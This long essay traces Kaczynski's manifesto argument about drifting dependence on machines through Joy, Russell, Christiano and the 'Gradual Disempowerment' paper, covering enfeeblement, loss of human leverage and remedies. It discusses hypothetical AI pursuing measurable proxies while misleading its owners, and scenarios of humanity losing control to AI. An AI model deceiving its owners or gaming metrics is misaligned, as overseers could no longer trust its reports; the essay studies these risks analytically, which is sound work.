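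Longer studies have mostly been small. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) tested the spatial memory of 50 drivers and found that those who had relied more on satellite navigation did worse when they had to find their way without it. Three years later they retested 13 of the drivers, and the heavier users had declined more. This makes it less likely that the result arose only because people with a poor sense of direction used navigation more, though 13 people are too few to be sure. Margondai and colleagues, who think AI erodes skills, call the overall evidence "convergent rather than conclusive".

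The Polish doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies before they started using the program, so they already had a skill to lose. A trainee who starts with the program may never acquire that skill, and a before-and-after comparison cannot detect this because the trainee has never worked without the program. Finding out would require following trainees who learned with and without AI for years, and testing both groups unaided. Hospitals would have to begin while they still have enough doctors who learned without AI to serve as the comparison.

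## Drifting into dependence on machines, from Kaczynski to Joy and Russell

If a hospital's doctors can no longer work without a program, the hospital can hire doctors from another that never used it, but a whole society that depended on machines would have nobody to hire. Samuel Butler, a sheep farmer in New Zealand who later became a novelist, warned in a newspaper letter in 1863 that people were becoming more subservient to machines every day. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people live alone in underground rooms where a Machine supplies everything they need, and they die when it breaks down because nobody remembers how to repair it.

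Kaczynski turned this old worry into an argument with distinct steps. It became the most widely read part of his manifesto.

### Paragraphs 172 and 173

FC began by supposing that computer scientists build machines that do everything better than people, so that no work needs human effort. People would then either let the machines make their own decisions or keep control of them. If people kept control, FC expected it to belong to a small elite, which raises separate questions about what happens to everyone else. Paragraph 173 covers the other case, and its argument has three steps:

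1. Machines make better decisions than people, so people let them make more and more.
2. The decisions that keep society running become so complex that people can no longer make them intelligently.
3. People depend on the machines so heavily that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

In FC's account, people drift into dependence on machines without the machines rebelling or anyone deliberately handing them power. Suppose a water company lets software control its pumps because the software wastes less water, then a few years later lets it schedule repairs too. Both choices are sensible, and nobody ever has to decide whether machines should run the water supply.

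The argument doesn't depend on the power process either. Someone who thinks Kaczynski was wrong about effort and purpose can still accept all three steps, which helps explain how readers who rejected the rest of the manifesto could take this part seriously.

At first, people trust the machines because they can compare results and see that the machines do better. Once the decisions are too complex to judge, people can rely only on the machines' past record. FC said nobody could guess how such machines would behave, so the argument leaves open whether their decisions would stay good.

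In the third step, FC concluded that people would have to accept *all* of the machines' decisions, but this does not follow from being unable to live without the machines. No large country could switch off its electricity without killing many people, yet governments close particular power stations and overrule the companies that run them. FC's conclusion would follow if the machines could only run as a single whole, or if people could no longer tell which decisions to overrule. The second possibility is more worrying, and it depends on how much understanding people lose.

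FC also applied the idea of dependence to industry itself, arguing in paragraph 3 that the bigger the industrial system grows, the more disastrous its breakdown will be, so it had better break down soon. But by 1995 people already depended on industry about as heavily as FC, in paragraph 173, predicts they will depend on AI. Synthetic fertiliser alone helps to feed nearly half the world's population. Kaczynski warned of a future in which switching off the machines would be deadly, yet the industrial breakdown he recommended would already have been deadly when he wrote.

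### Kurzweil's quotation and Joy's essay

Ray Kurzweil printed the passage in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) under the heading "The New Luddite Challenge". He thought Kaczynski had described real dangers, but answered that there were too many people and too little wild nature left for anyone to go back. This is a weak reply to an argument about dependence, since it concedes that people already cannot do without technology.

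After reading the passage in Kurzweil's preprint, Joy began handing the book to friends and watching their reactions when they learned who had written the passage. He also flew to Los Angeles to consult Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, about Kurzweil's prediction that people would merge with robots. Hillis told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Hillis seemed at peace with this, but FC expected people to lose control in much the same way.

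Joy kept the structure of the argument in paragraph 173, where a series of small, sensible choices adds up to dependence, but he reached a different conclusion. In his *Wired* essay, a series of small, sensible advances in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules) adds up to an enormous power to destroy. He pointed out that an engineered germ or a microscopic robot could copy itself and spread, while a bomb explodes only once. He also thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, whereas nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities.

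Kaczynski thought modern people had too little power over their own lives, but Joy feared that a few people would soon have far too much power over everyone else. Joy remarked that it was lucky Kaczynski had been a mathematician and not a molecular biologist.

For Joy, extinction became the main danger. He cited guesses by the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk at 30% or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity "a better than even chance" of coming through. Joy discussed lost purpose only briefly near the end, writing that to be happy, people need "meaningful challenges" and enough scope for their abilities. He did not ask where they would find such challenges if machines did everything better, although the passage that had alarmed him began with that assumption. His proposed remedy, relinquishment, also addressed destruction far more than the loss of purpose.

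Joy's best historical evidence for drift was the atomic bomb. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues at Los Alamos had set out to build one because they feared that Hitler would get it first. When Germany surrendered in May 1945, some physicists suggested stopping, but Oppenheimer argued for continuing so that the new United Nations would know about such weapons. Joy found this reason strange and thought it more likely that the project had built up momentum. One physicist, Joseph Rotblat, had left Los Alamos in late 1944, when he learned that Germany was not close to a bomb. People could leave, but the project went on without them, which is roughly what Ellul meant when he said that individuals hardly matter to technical progress.

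### What Brown and Duguid thought Joy had left out

The essay drew immediate attention. On 1 April 2000 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter brought Joy, Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec together at Stanford to discuss whether robots would replace humanity by 2100. Moravec had already written that they would, and Joy had quoted his comparison of humans with the marsupials of South America, which nearly all died out after better-adapted mammals arrived from the north.

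John Seely Brown, the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote the best-known reply, *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists* (2000). They argued that Joy had left society out of his account of technology. Governments, courts, markets and protest movements respond to a technology as it develops, and so change its course. One of their examples was genetically modified food, which had seemed unstoppable until the public turned against it.

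Joy had recorded some of the same evidence. His essay mentions that American officials had approved about 50 genetically modified crops for unlimited release, and that the public was uneasy and seemed to want labels on the food. American farmers now plant modified varieties on more than 90% of their maize and soya fields, while European farmers grow hardly any. Brown and Duguid were therefore right that societies can steer such a technology.

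Joy's critics were also right to doubt his timetable for nanotechnology. He thought the breakthrough to *assemblers*, molecular machines that could build almost anything, was quite likely within twenty years. Twenty-six years later, nobody has built one. The chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that they were impossible because a machine's "fingers" would be too fat and sticky to place single atoms. Joy's forecast for computers has held up much better. He expected them to be powerful enough for human-level intelligence by about 2030, which seems far more plausible now than it did to his critics in 2000.

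But society may notice a harm too late, as Collingridge warned. An engineered plague might spread too quickly for anyone to respond. Dependence on machines may grow too gradually to notice, because each step is pleasant and nothing goes visibly wrong for years. The people who are supposed to respond may also be growing dependent on machines. A regulator who needs an AI system to make sense of a bank's AI system is in no position to judge whether banks rely on AI too much. Brown and Duguid's reply is therefore stronger against Joy's essay than against the Kaczynski paragraph that inspired it.

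### Enfeeblement

Researchers in AI safety revived the argument as *enfeeblement*, the loss of skill and of the will to act that comes from leaving tasks to machines. Stuart Russell discussed it near the end of *Human Compatible* (2019), a book mainly about how to design machines that defer to human preferences. He estimated that the roughly hundred billion people who have ever lived spent about a trillion years learning and teaching, or some ten years each. They had to, because knowledge in a book has no effect until somebody reads and understands it. AI can use knowledge as well as store it, so a young person might reasonably ask why she should spend years learning what a machine can already do. If everyone her age reasons the same way, eventually no one will understand how their civilisation works.

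Russell's version needs fewer assumptions than FC's. In paragraph 173, FC supposes that decisions become too complex for people. Russell's argument doesn't require this, because people who had never studied a sewage works wouldn't understand one even if it were no more complicated than today's. Russell also describes a generation that never chose to depend on machines and has no memory of doing without them.

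People still learn to do things that machines do better. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and chess is more popular now than it was then. But people learn chess because they enjoy it, and few would study water treatment for fun, even though it keeps people alive. The skills most likely to disappear are therefore the dull ones, including some that people need to survive.

Russell thought the solution had to be mainly cultural: people would have to come to value ability and independence more than comfort. He compared a well-designed machine to a parent who lets a child tie her own shoelaces. The chatbot that gave Turkish pupils hints without answers is a small working example. But a company whose assistant often declined to help would probably lose customers, so schools or employers may need to insist on such designs.

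In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika named enfeeblement as one of eight hazards, alongside others such as weapons and deception. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), they and Thomas Woodside sorted the dangers into four groups and treated enfeeblement as a result of competition between companies. They described a gradual slide into dependence, without any coup by machines. As problems become faster and more complex, they argued, people hand more tasks to AI for convenience, until the only practical way to manage the problems is to rely on AI even more.

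This is very close to paragraph 173, but it adds competition. In FC's account, people hand decisions to machines because the results are better, so a company that foresaw the danger could keep its own staff in charge. If rivals were competing for its customers, foreseeing the danger would not be enough. Later work on *gradual disempowerment* extends the argument from lost skills to institutions that no longer need people.

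### How specialists ranked the danger

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 specialists about 24 risks in three rounds from September to November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons between rounds and can change their minds. One risk, "loss of human agency and autonomy", covers people delegating key decisions to AI and AI making decisions that reduce human control. Its definition adds that people may end up feeling disempowered, unable to shape a fulfilling life or "cognitively enfeebled". This single item therefore combines purpose, individual self-direction and arguably collective self-direction.

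This risk did not make the top five for expected severity over the next five years, or when Saeri and colleagues asked each specialist to pick the three risks that worried them most. Dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, and weapons and cyberattacks led the severity ranking. A related risk, overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it, came eighth by concern but twentieth by severity. Power centralisation made both top fives, and the specialists gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. They were more worried by something close to FC's other case, in which an elite keeps control of the machines, than by the case in which nobody controls them.

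The specialists estimated that, even if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, each of the 24 risks would have at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. They mostly work on AI risks, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than other experts and less accurate than practised forecasters.

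The method probably also pushed loss of agency down the severity ranking. The specialists rated ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, and damage to privacy and democracy, but not loss of skill or purpose. The people in Forster's story might have looked fairly safe on such a scale until shortly before the Machine stopped. Five years is also short for a process that Russell expects to work through children's education. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that sudden harms may be easier to picture on their scale than gradual ones.

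Some of the specialists' written comments resemble paragraph 173. One chose loss of agency as a top concern because people would probably neglect it, even though the best chance of preventing the worst outcomes might come within five years. They feared that millions of AI agents would interact in ways nobody intended, while society relied on them too much to "just turn it off" and find the fault. Another put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, or 5% with precautions, and argued that cheap precautions seldom address gradual changes. The research team's own summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, similarly says that safeguards on AI models alone may not solve structural problems such as the replacement of human labour, and that governments may also need labour protections and competition policy.

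### How far the three steps had gone by 2026

The first step describes 2026 fairly well. People let AI write most of the code at leading AI companies, answer customers' complaints and sort job applications. But they do not always wait until machines do the work better than they can. Lawyers in several countries have filed court documents citing cases that a chatbot had invented. One specialist in the Delphi study noted that a single mistake of this kind could easily cost $10,000. Those lawyers relied on the chatbot because it was quick and cheap, so people could come to depend on machines whose decisions are worse than their own.

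How far people delegate decisions to machines depends on cost, law and who takes the blame, as well as on accuracy. Doctors and judges still make most decisions themselves, even where simple formulas tend to predict slightly better. Since 2018, European Union law has given people a right, with exceptions, to refuse fully automated decisions that have legal effects.

The second step has already happened in a few places, and it has done less damage than FC expected. On 6 May 2010, heavy selling by trading programs sent American share prices down about 9%, and most of the loss disappeared within half an hour. Regulators took almost five months to publish an explanation, but nobody had to understand the crash to halt it. Prices began to recover after a Chicago exchange automatically stopped trading in one contract for five seconds. The people who wrote the rule for that pause had exercised their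 control in advance, when they had time to think.

Checking a decision can also be much easier than making it. A computer may need hours to work out a school timetable, but a teacher can quickly see whether it puts two classes in the same room. People are more likely to lose control when results take years to appear, as with pension policy, or when there are too many decisions to check. Automatic tests catch many errors in AI-written code, but a programmer who approves thousands of lines a day cannot read them all carefully.

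The third step has not happened with AI yet. Italy provided a partial test in the spring of 2023, when its data protection authority ordered a halt that made ChatGPT unavailable there for about four weeks. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared the work of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Some of them probably got around the ban, since the use of tools for evading censorship rose. ChatGPT had also been available for only four months, which was too short a time for them to forget how to work without it.

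People have handed over far more since then, and a sudden loss of all AI systems in 2026 would do real economic damage. But the staff who run water, power and food supplies could mostly keep them running without AI. Ordinary software is closer to FC's description. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most services were back within days because technicians knew how to repair the machines by hand, often one at a time.

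### What would make delegation irreversible

Switching a system off amounts to suicide only if people run out of what it supplies before they can get it another way. They can wait months for new software, but only days for clean water. How quickly they can return to an older method depends largely on how many people still know how to use it.

Suppose a country has 1,000 engineers who can run the electricity grid without AI, would need 200 of them in an emergency, and loses 5% of them to retirement each year. If it trains no successors, it has 1,000 × 0.95^*n* engineers left after *n* years, and falls below 200 in year 32. The power stays on throughout, so nobody notices when switching off the AI stops being an option. If the country instead trains 20 new engineers a year, the number levels off at 400, twice what it needs. Keeping the option open is fairly cheap in this example. But the engineers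 would also have to practise, as the airline pilots' difficulties in the simulator suggest, and a finance minister could cut the funding in any year without visible harm.

People have sometimes reversed a decision to rely on machines. In the late 1990s the United States Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, but it started again in 2015 because an enemy might jam or hack satellite navigation. The Netherlands returned to paper ballots after activists showed in 2006 that they could tamper with its voting machines. In both cases people still knew the old method and could return to it without much difficulty.

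The number of independent systems also matters. If suppliers use different AI models, a hospital or a power company can drop a system that behaves badly and switch to another. But if nearly all of them build on the same model, a fault in it could appear everywhere at once, and the only way to stop it might be to shut down every system built on it. FC's inference from dependence to obedience would then be much harder to reject.

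Competition could make delegation irreversible even where everyone still has the skills. An air force that insists on human decisions could lose its aircraft to an enemy whose machines react in a fraction of a second. Its pilots might know how to fly without AI, and its commanders might want them to, but they could safely go back only if the enemy did the same. By contrast, a Dutch town that counts paper ballots is at no disadvantage when a foreign town counts electronically.

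## What happens when institutions no longer need people

Governments and companies need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. This gives ordinary people some influence over them, even those who have never voted or gone on strike. If AI could fill these roles, people might lose that influence even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

### Paragraphs 119 and 174

In paragraph 119 of the manifesto, FC asserted that the industrial system "does not and cannot exist to satisfy human needs". FC granted that the system satisfies many of those needs, but only as far as doing so helps it run. On this view, people get food because production would stop if they starved, and they get help with psychological problems, when convenient, because production would suffer if too many became depressed or rebellious. FC thought this was true of any technological society, whatever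 its government's ideology.

"The system" is shorthand for millions of people with their own motives, some of whom look after others who contribute nothing to production. Rich countries spend about 8% of their national income on public pensions, mostly for people who have retired. FC could answer that workers would cooperate less if they expected to be abandoned at seventy. But pensioners also vote in large numbers, and many younger people think they owe the old a decent life. Usefulness is therefore one of several protections, though FC treats it as the only one in paragraph 119.

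FC added in paragraphs 143 and 144 that human nature had always limited what a society could demand. Rulers who pushed people too far faced rebellion, crime, evasion of work or a falling birth rate, and their society broke down or lost out to a more efficient one. FC expected drugs, propaganda and genetic engineering to remove this limit by changing people so that they could bear more.

Paragraph 174 describes a simpler way to remove it. If machines did all the work and people kept control of them, FC expected that control to belong to a tiny elite. Ordinary people might still run their own cars and computers, but the elite would no longer need their labour, and they would be "superfluous, a useless burden on the system". A ruthless elite might kill them. A humane one might use propaganda or biological methods to lower the birth rate until they died out. (FC also imagined a kinder elite that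 would keep everyone comfortable and busy.)

An elite with no use for people would still need a reason to kill them, and if machines produced plenty of everything, feeding the whole population would cost very little. The passage is more convincing as an argument that people would lose protection, because a ruler who already wanted to mistreat them would have one less practical reason to hold back. Government responses to falling birth rates show how such a reason works today. Birth rates have fallen below replacement level in more than half the world's countries without any elite planning it, and governments such as South Korea's now pay people to have children, partly because they will need workers and taxpayers.

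### Christiano's argument about measurement

An early version of the argument within AI safety appeared in March 2019, in Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*. Christiano, an alignment researcher then at OpenAI, expected AI to help people far more with goals they can measure quickly than with goals they cannot. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would bring about the society he wants, because no quick test shows whether the help succeeded.

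Institutions already rely on measurable substitutes for what people want, such as profit or the number of reported crimes. Christiano thought that powerful AI would pursue these substitutes until they no longer matched the real aims. Police forces might reduce complaints by hiding their failures and intimidating people who complain. Legislators might pass laws that only seem to solve problems and tell persuasive stories about how well they work. Investors might own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while their advisers only convinced them that they had succeeded. Winner saw a milder form of this in the college entrance test, where schools taught what a machine could mark.

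People already produce misleading figures without AI. In 2014 inspectors audited police records in England and Wales and found that police were failing to record about 19% of the crimes reported to them, more than 800,000 a year. Statisticians could also compare the figures with a separate survey of victims. Christiano accepted that people would keep correcting such problems for a while. He feared that the corrections would eventually become too complicated for people to work out, and that they would then need AI to do it, which they would have to train on something measurable. He doubted that there would be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong, since people really would be getting richer.

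In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that this halfway state would not last. People with fairly well-aligned AI would use it to build better-aligned AI and undo most of the damage, while people who had lost the power to do that would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano agreed that the period he had described might be brief. He added that he expected people to solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe, and that his story described what would happen if they did not.

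### Gradual disempowerment

In January 2025 Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas, Nora Ammann, Deger Turan, David Krueger and David Duvenaud argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence even if developers did solve that problem. They warned that the loss could be permanent and worldwide, and could end in human extinction. They presented a version of the paper at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

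Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures broadly give people what they want. They think there are two reasons. People deliberately steer these systems, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also cannot run without human work and thought, which limits how far they can drift from human interests. This second protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

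Most people live on wages, and companies compete to sell them things. As AI replaces workers, more income goes to whoever owns the machines, and companies have less reason to serve people who have only their labour to sell. A growing part of the economy could consist of AI-run companies selling chips, electricity and software to one another.

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. In the United States, individual income taxes and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of federal revenue. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent its citizens. Soldiers can refuse orders. In August 1991, members of an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building during the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev, which collapsed within three days. A government with automated weapons would not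 face that risk unless somebody had designed the weapons to refuse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also makes a less familiar argument about culture. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of notes on the paper, praises its point that cultures have so far had to keep people alive and productive, because those that didn't tended to disappear. The Shakers, an American sect that required celibacy, had several thousand members in the nineteenth century and have only a handful today. If AI systems could write, recommend and repeat ideas themselves, an idea could spread even if it was disastrous for the people who believed it. This is the most speculative part of the paper, since people would still choose what to watch and read.

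Each of these systems can normally restrain the others. Voters can tax a company, and newspapers can expose a corrupt minister. Kulveit and colleagues think that the same connections could also spread damage from one system to another. Companies that profit from replacing people could spend some of the money on lobbying and winning over the public, then use the more favourable laws to replace more people. A government that no longer needed its citizens' taxes could use AI to make it harder for them to organise.

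The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz endorsed the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025) and passed on one reader's estimate that the "gradual" process might take only five to ten years. But he thought the paper overstated the link between taxation and representation. In his view, ordinary people already have little influence, and what they have comes largely from their ability to rebel or stop working.

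### An illustrative country that stops living on wages

A hypothetical country has ten million adults, so few of whom own capital that we can leave them out of the averages. The government takes 30% of all income. Over twenty years, AI takes over most jobs, the economy quadruples, and the government starts paying every adult $20,000 a year. The figures are invented and only illustrate how the incentives change.

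| | At the start | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|
| National income | $500 billion | $2,000 billion |
| Wages | $300 billion | $100 billion |
| Income from capital | $200 billion | $1,900 billion |
| Tax from wages | $90 billion | $30 billion |
| Tax from capital | $60 billion | $570 billion |
| Payments to adults | none | $200 billion |
| Average adult's income after tax and payments | $21,000 | $27,000 |

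After twenty years, the average adult is almost 30% richer. But people who live on wages and payments receive 13.5% of national income, down from 42%, and wages supply 5% of the government's revenue, down from 60%. At the start, a general strike would have cut off most of that revenue. Now a strike would barely reduce it, while a few owners of AI companies could threaten to move abroad and take nearly all of it with them.

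Each adult used to pay $9,000 in tax. Now each pays $3,000 and costs the government $20,000. The law has not changed, and everyone still has a vote. But a finance minister looking only at the budget would now want fewer citizens, when before he or she would have wanted more.

People can also become richer and still have less to live on, if AI companies compete with them for land and electricity. Suppose that each adult's income rises from $21,000 to $27,000, while housing and energy costs rise from $8,000 to $20,000. The money left for everything else falls from $13,000 to $7,000. There are already signs of this competition. The independent monitor of PJM, the largest electricity grid operator in the United States, attributed about $9.3 billion of the cost of one 2024 auction for generating capacity to data centres. But if AI also made building and generating power much cheaper, housing and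 energy prices could fall, so a shrinking share of income does not have to lead to poverty.

### What oil states show

Some governments already fund themselves with money that their citizens do not earn. Political scientists call the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments and slower growth than their wealth would suggest the *resource curse*. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine adapted the idea in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), arguing that AI would give powerful people a similar reason to stop investing in everyone else.

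The evidence about oil is mixed. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But many oil states were autocracies before oil was found there. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, in some cases from 1800, and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew.

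Kuwait's government charges its citizens no income tax and employs most of those who work. It also gives them free health care, which many governments that depend on taxes don't provide. But when the emir suspended parliament in 2024, Kuwaitis could do little about it. Kuwait fits a prediction that citizens would lose their say in government much better than a prediction that rulers would let them starve.

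Norway is the usual counterexample. It was a stable democracy before it struck oil in 1969, and it has since saved about $2 trillion in a public fund. This suggests that institutions can survive a windfall if they are already strong. However, Norway still depends on its people, who do the country's work and pay most of the taxes that fund the state. Even an absolute monarch with oil needs soldiers and police. No government has yet been able to do without people altogether, so the comparison with oil may understate the danger.

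The comparison with oil may also exaggerate the danger. A ruler can seize a few oilfields with a small army, and oil wealth often holds back a country's other industries. AI could raise output in almost every industry, and a ruler would find the revenue harder to capture if many people and companies could run their own capable systems.

### How close this is to Kaczynski's argument

Paragraph 119 and *Gradual Disempowerment* share the premise that institutions treat people well because they need them. Kaczynski treated this need as the only reason, while *Gradual Disempowerment* also counts votes and consumer choices as real influences. It can therefore explain why pensioners do well, and why people might save something by strengthening those influences.

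They also disagree about when the danger began. Kaczynski believed industrial society had already subordinated people to its needs and AI would only complete the process, while Kulveit and colleagues think modern institutions have served people fairly well and that AI threatens an arrangement worth keeping.

In paragraph 174, a human elite remains in charge and decides what to do with everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues describe a loss of power that can happen without anyone deciding on it. It could eventually affect the rich too, because competition pushes owners to let their AI systems act alone. Their view is closer to paragraph 163, where FC predicted that only a few people would have any real power, and that even they would have very little freedom in using it.

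A democracy that kept firm control of AI would avoid much of what Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it would not give people autonomy in Kaczynski's sense, which requires them to control their own lives as individuals or as members of small groups.

The resemblance is not evidence that Kaczynski influenced the paper. Its six core claims do not mention him, Ellul or Joy. *Gradual disempowerment*, a problem profile from the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, has a reading list of recent work on AI that includes Christiano and Hendrycks but none of the older critics. Christiano wrote that none of his concerns were novel, but the only person he named was a fellow researcher, whom he thanked for an example. Joy brought paragraph 174 to a wide audience in 2000, so some indirect influence is possible. But anyone who asks why rulers look after their subjects could arrive at the same idea independently.

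### Could people keep control through AI that they own?

The economist Tyler Cowen thought the paper had missed how widely people would own AI. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), on his blog Marginal Revolution, he pointed out that people were already copying DeepSeek, a leading Chinese model, very cheaply. He expected a decentralised future with many checks and balances. He also observed that one person would have almost no bargaining power if everyone else united against them, yet societies hardly ever unite to exploit a law-abiding individual. He saw no reason to expect AI systems to unite against humanity either, since Chinese and American ones would have trouble cooperating.

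Mowshowitz replied, correctly, that the paper does not depend on AI systems uniting against anyone. In the illustrative country, people lose their leverage without any conspiracy. Cowen's lone individual is also weak evidence of what would happen to everyone at once. A court that protects one unimportant person applies rules that protect millions of others, many of whom the state needs. If the state needed almost none of them, it would have less reason to uphold those rules.

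Cowen also asked when humans had ever been in control. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, 2014) compared 1,779 proposed policies with surveys of what Americans wanted. Ordinary citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect after accounting for those of affluent people and organised groups. Other political scientists replied that middle-income and rich Americans agreed on about nine in ten of the proposals, and that when they disagreed, the rich got their way only slightly more often. On that reading, ordinary people do fairly well in American politics partly because they usually want the same things as the rich. AI could change this if a few people lived on its profits and everyone else lived on state payments.

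Shareholders are a better test of whether owners can keep control of something they do not understand. In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, one co-author admitted to having very little idea what the companies they held shares in were doing. A critic answered that those companies still work largely for their shareholders' benefit, and expected that AI-run companies would too. The critic thought people would stay in charge if AI systems did not seriously deceive their owners and had no strong property rights of their own, and if there was no all-out world war. Another participant doubted that denying AI systems legal rights would be enough, because a person could lend one a name and a bank account.

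Duvenaud replied with examples from English history in an interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they missed out on most of the wealth it created. English kings once held absolute power and ended up as figureheads. These cases show that owners can lose power slowly while keeping their property. But the power went to manufacturers, ministers and eventually voters, all human, and some of the old landowning families are still among the richest in Britain. The cases therefore support the prediction of a shrinking share better than the prediction of losing everything.

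The critic on LessWrong expected power to pass to a small number of people rather than to nobody. That would be little comfort to most people. The richest tenth of American households own almost nine-tenths of household-held shares, so a future in which only shareholders kept control would look much like the one described in paragraph 174, although the elite might be generous.

### Why wouldn't aligned assistants warn people?

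A sceptic in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* doubted that disempowerment could go far if developers could easily align each AI system with the person it worked for. Such a system would presumably warn its user if they were about to lose all influence. People do not want to end up powerless, so they would ask their systems what was going to happen, dislike the answer, and ask what to do about it.

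A warning helps most when the person warned can solve the problem alone. Suppose an assistant tells a shop owner that if every shop automates its tills, the town's workers will lose their leverage over the council. She may believe it and still automate, because keeping her cashiers would cost her money and do almost nothing to preserve that leverage. Scott Alexander's fish farmers were in the same position. Aligned assistants could help people negotiate an agreement, which is an advantage over the past, but people would still have to want one and enforce it.

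Some people would not want to hear the warning. A participant in the same discussion proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", which holds that an AI that follows people's preferences will not supply wisdom they lack. Someone who prefers not to question a cherished belief, or cares more about this year than about the next thirty, could have a perfectly obedient assistant and still end up badly off. Developers could build assistants that encouraged people to think further ahead, but the developers would be deciding which of a person's wishes to favour, and that person would have less control even if the results were better.

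It may not matter if many people ignore good advice, provided that others take it. In the discussion, Christiano considers a world in which people hold 99% of the resources and unaligned AI holds 1%. If the AI spends everything it has on shaping the future and short-sighted people spend only a tenth of what they have, the AI gets 1 ÷ (1 + 9.9), or about 9%, of the influence, and people keep the rest. Another participant argued from this that people who ignored AI advice would cause a limited loss, but accepted that if only 1% of people listened, humanity's control over the future might fall to a hundredth of what it could have been.

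A commenter on the LessWrong version of Mowshowitz's essay thought that *corrigibility* would solve the problem. A corrigible AI helps people notice its mistakes and lets them correct it or shut it down. This would usefully allow each owner to reverse course, but it would not necessarily help people who owned no AI, or who would lose their business to a competitor if they shut theirs down.

### Later models and proposed remedies

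*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) tries to set out the process more exactly in a flowchart. Capable AI leads to widespread use, companies replace workers, and people can no longer afford what they need to survive. Because no single AI system causes this outcome and nobody intends it, the paper concludes that much of the prevention has to come after developers release their systems, through how society adopts AI and meets people's needs. The flowchart shows where a government could intervene. A basic income, for example, would break the last link, though recipients would still depend on whoever paid it.

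Subramanyam Sahoo's *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment* (2026) adds loss of skill to this argument. In this account, people hand over decisions to AI because it is faster, forget how to make those decisions, and then cannot resist handing over more. This enfeeblement would make it harder for people to defend their influence just when institutions had less reason to respect it.

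*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises the gradual scenarios, including Kulveit and colleagues' version, for assuming that AI will keep improving without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending, because companies may invest less in AI if their customers have lost their incomes, and voters who have lost their jobs may elect a government that restricts it. But the gradual scenarios only require AI to become good enough to do most jobs cheaply. After that, people could go on losing influence even if AI stopped improving.

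In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), Sienicki and Sienicki agree that people could be permanently disempowered while living in material comfort, but argue that handing over tasks does not by itself amount to this. People may still have the right to make the important decisions, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A convincing forecast would have to explain why each of these safeguards stopped working. *Gradual Disempowerment* explains well why people might lose the incentive or leverage to use them, but is less clear about why nobody would manage to do so before it was too late. 80,000 Hours thinks the problem could be very important, but is very uncertain how likely it is.

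Kulveit and colleagues wrote that nobody had a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. They suggested measuring how much influence people have, taxing AI revenue progressively and sharing out the proceeds, requiring human approval for key decisions, and giving people AI delegates to represent their interests. Mowshowitz thought the tax was worth trying but doubted human approval would achieve much. A supervisor who does not understand a decision has little basis for refusing it, and an employer may replace a supervisor who slows things down. He was more hopeful about asking a well-aligned AI for a solution, provided people had not already taken irreversible steps.

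If people have influence because institutions need them, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, then the timing of a remedy matters as much as the choice of remedy. Workers can press for a share of AI revenue by threatening to stop work, but only while somebody still needs them to do it. A law passed while they have that leverage could still be repealed after they lose it. It would be safer if people owned the shares themselves, or if the constitution protected their payments, because a government would then have to take something away from them openly.

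## Whether life can have a purpose when machines do everything better

People with a secure income would still need something to do with their time, and Kaczynski thought even well-meaning rulers would have no good solution to this. In paragraph 174 of his manifesto, he imagined "soft-hearted liberals" controlling the machines and looking after everyone else. They would meet all physical needs, have every child raised in psychologically healthy conditions, and give each person "a wholesome hobby to keep him busy". Anyone still dissatisfied would get "treatment". Kaczynski expected life to be so purposeless that the rulers would have to alter people, either to remove their need for the power process or to turn it toward something harmless. He thought the altered people might be happy, but he compared them to domestic animals.

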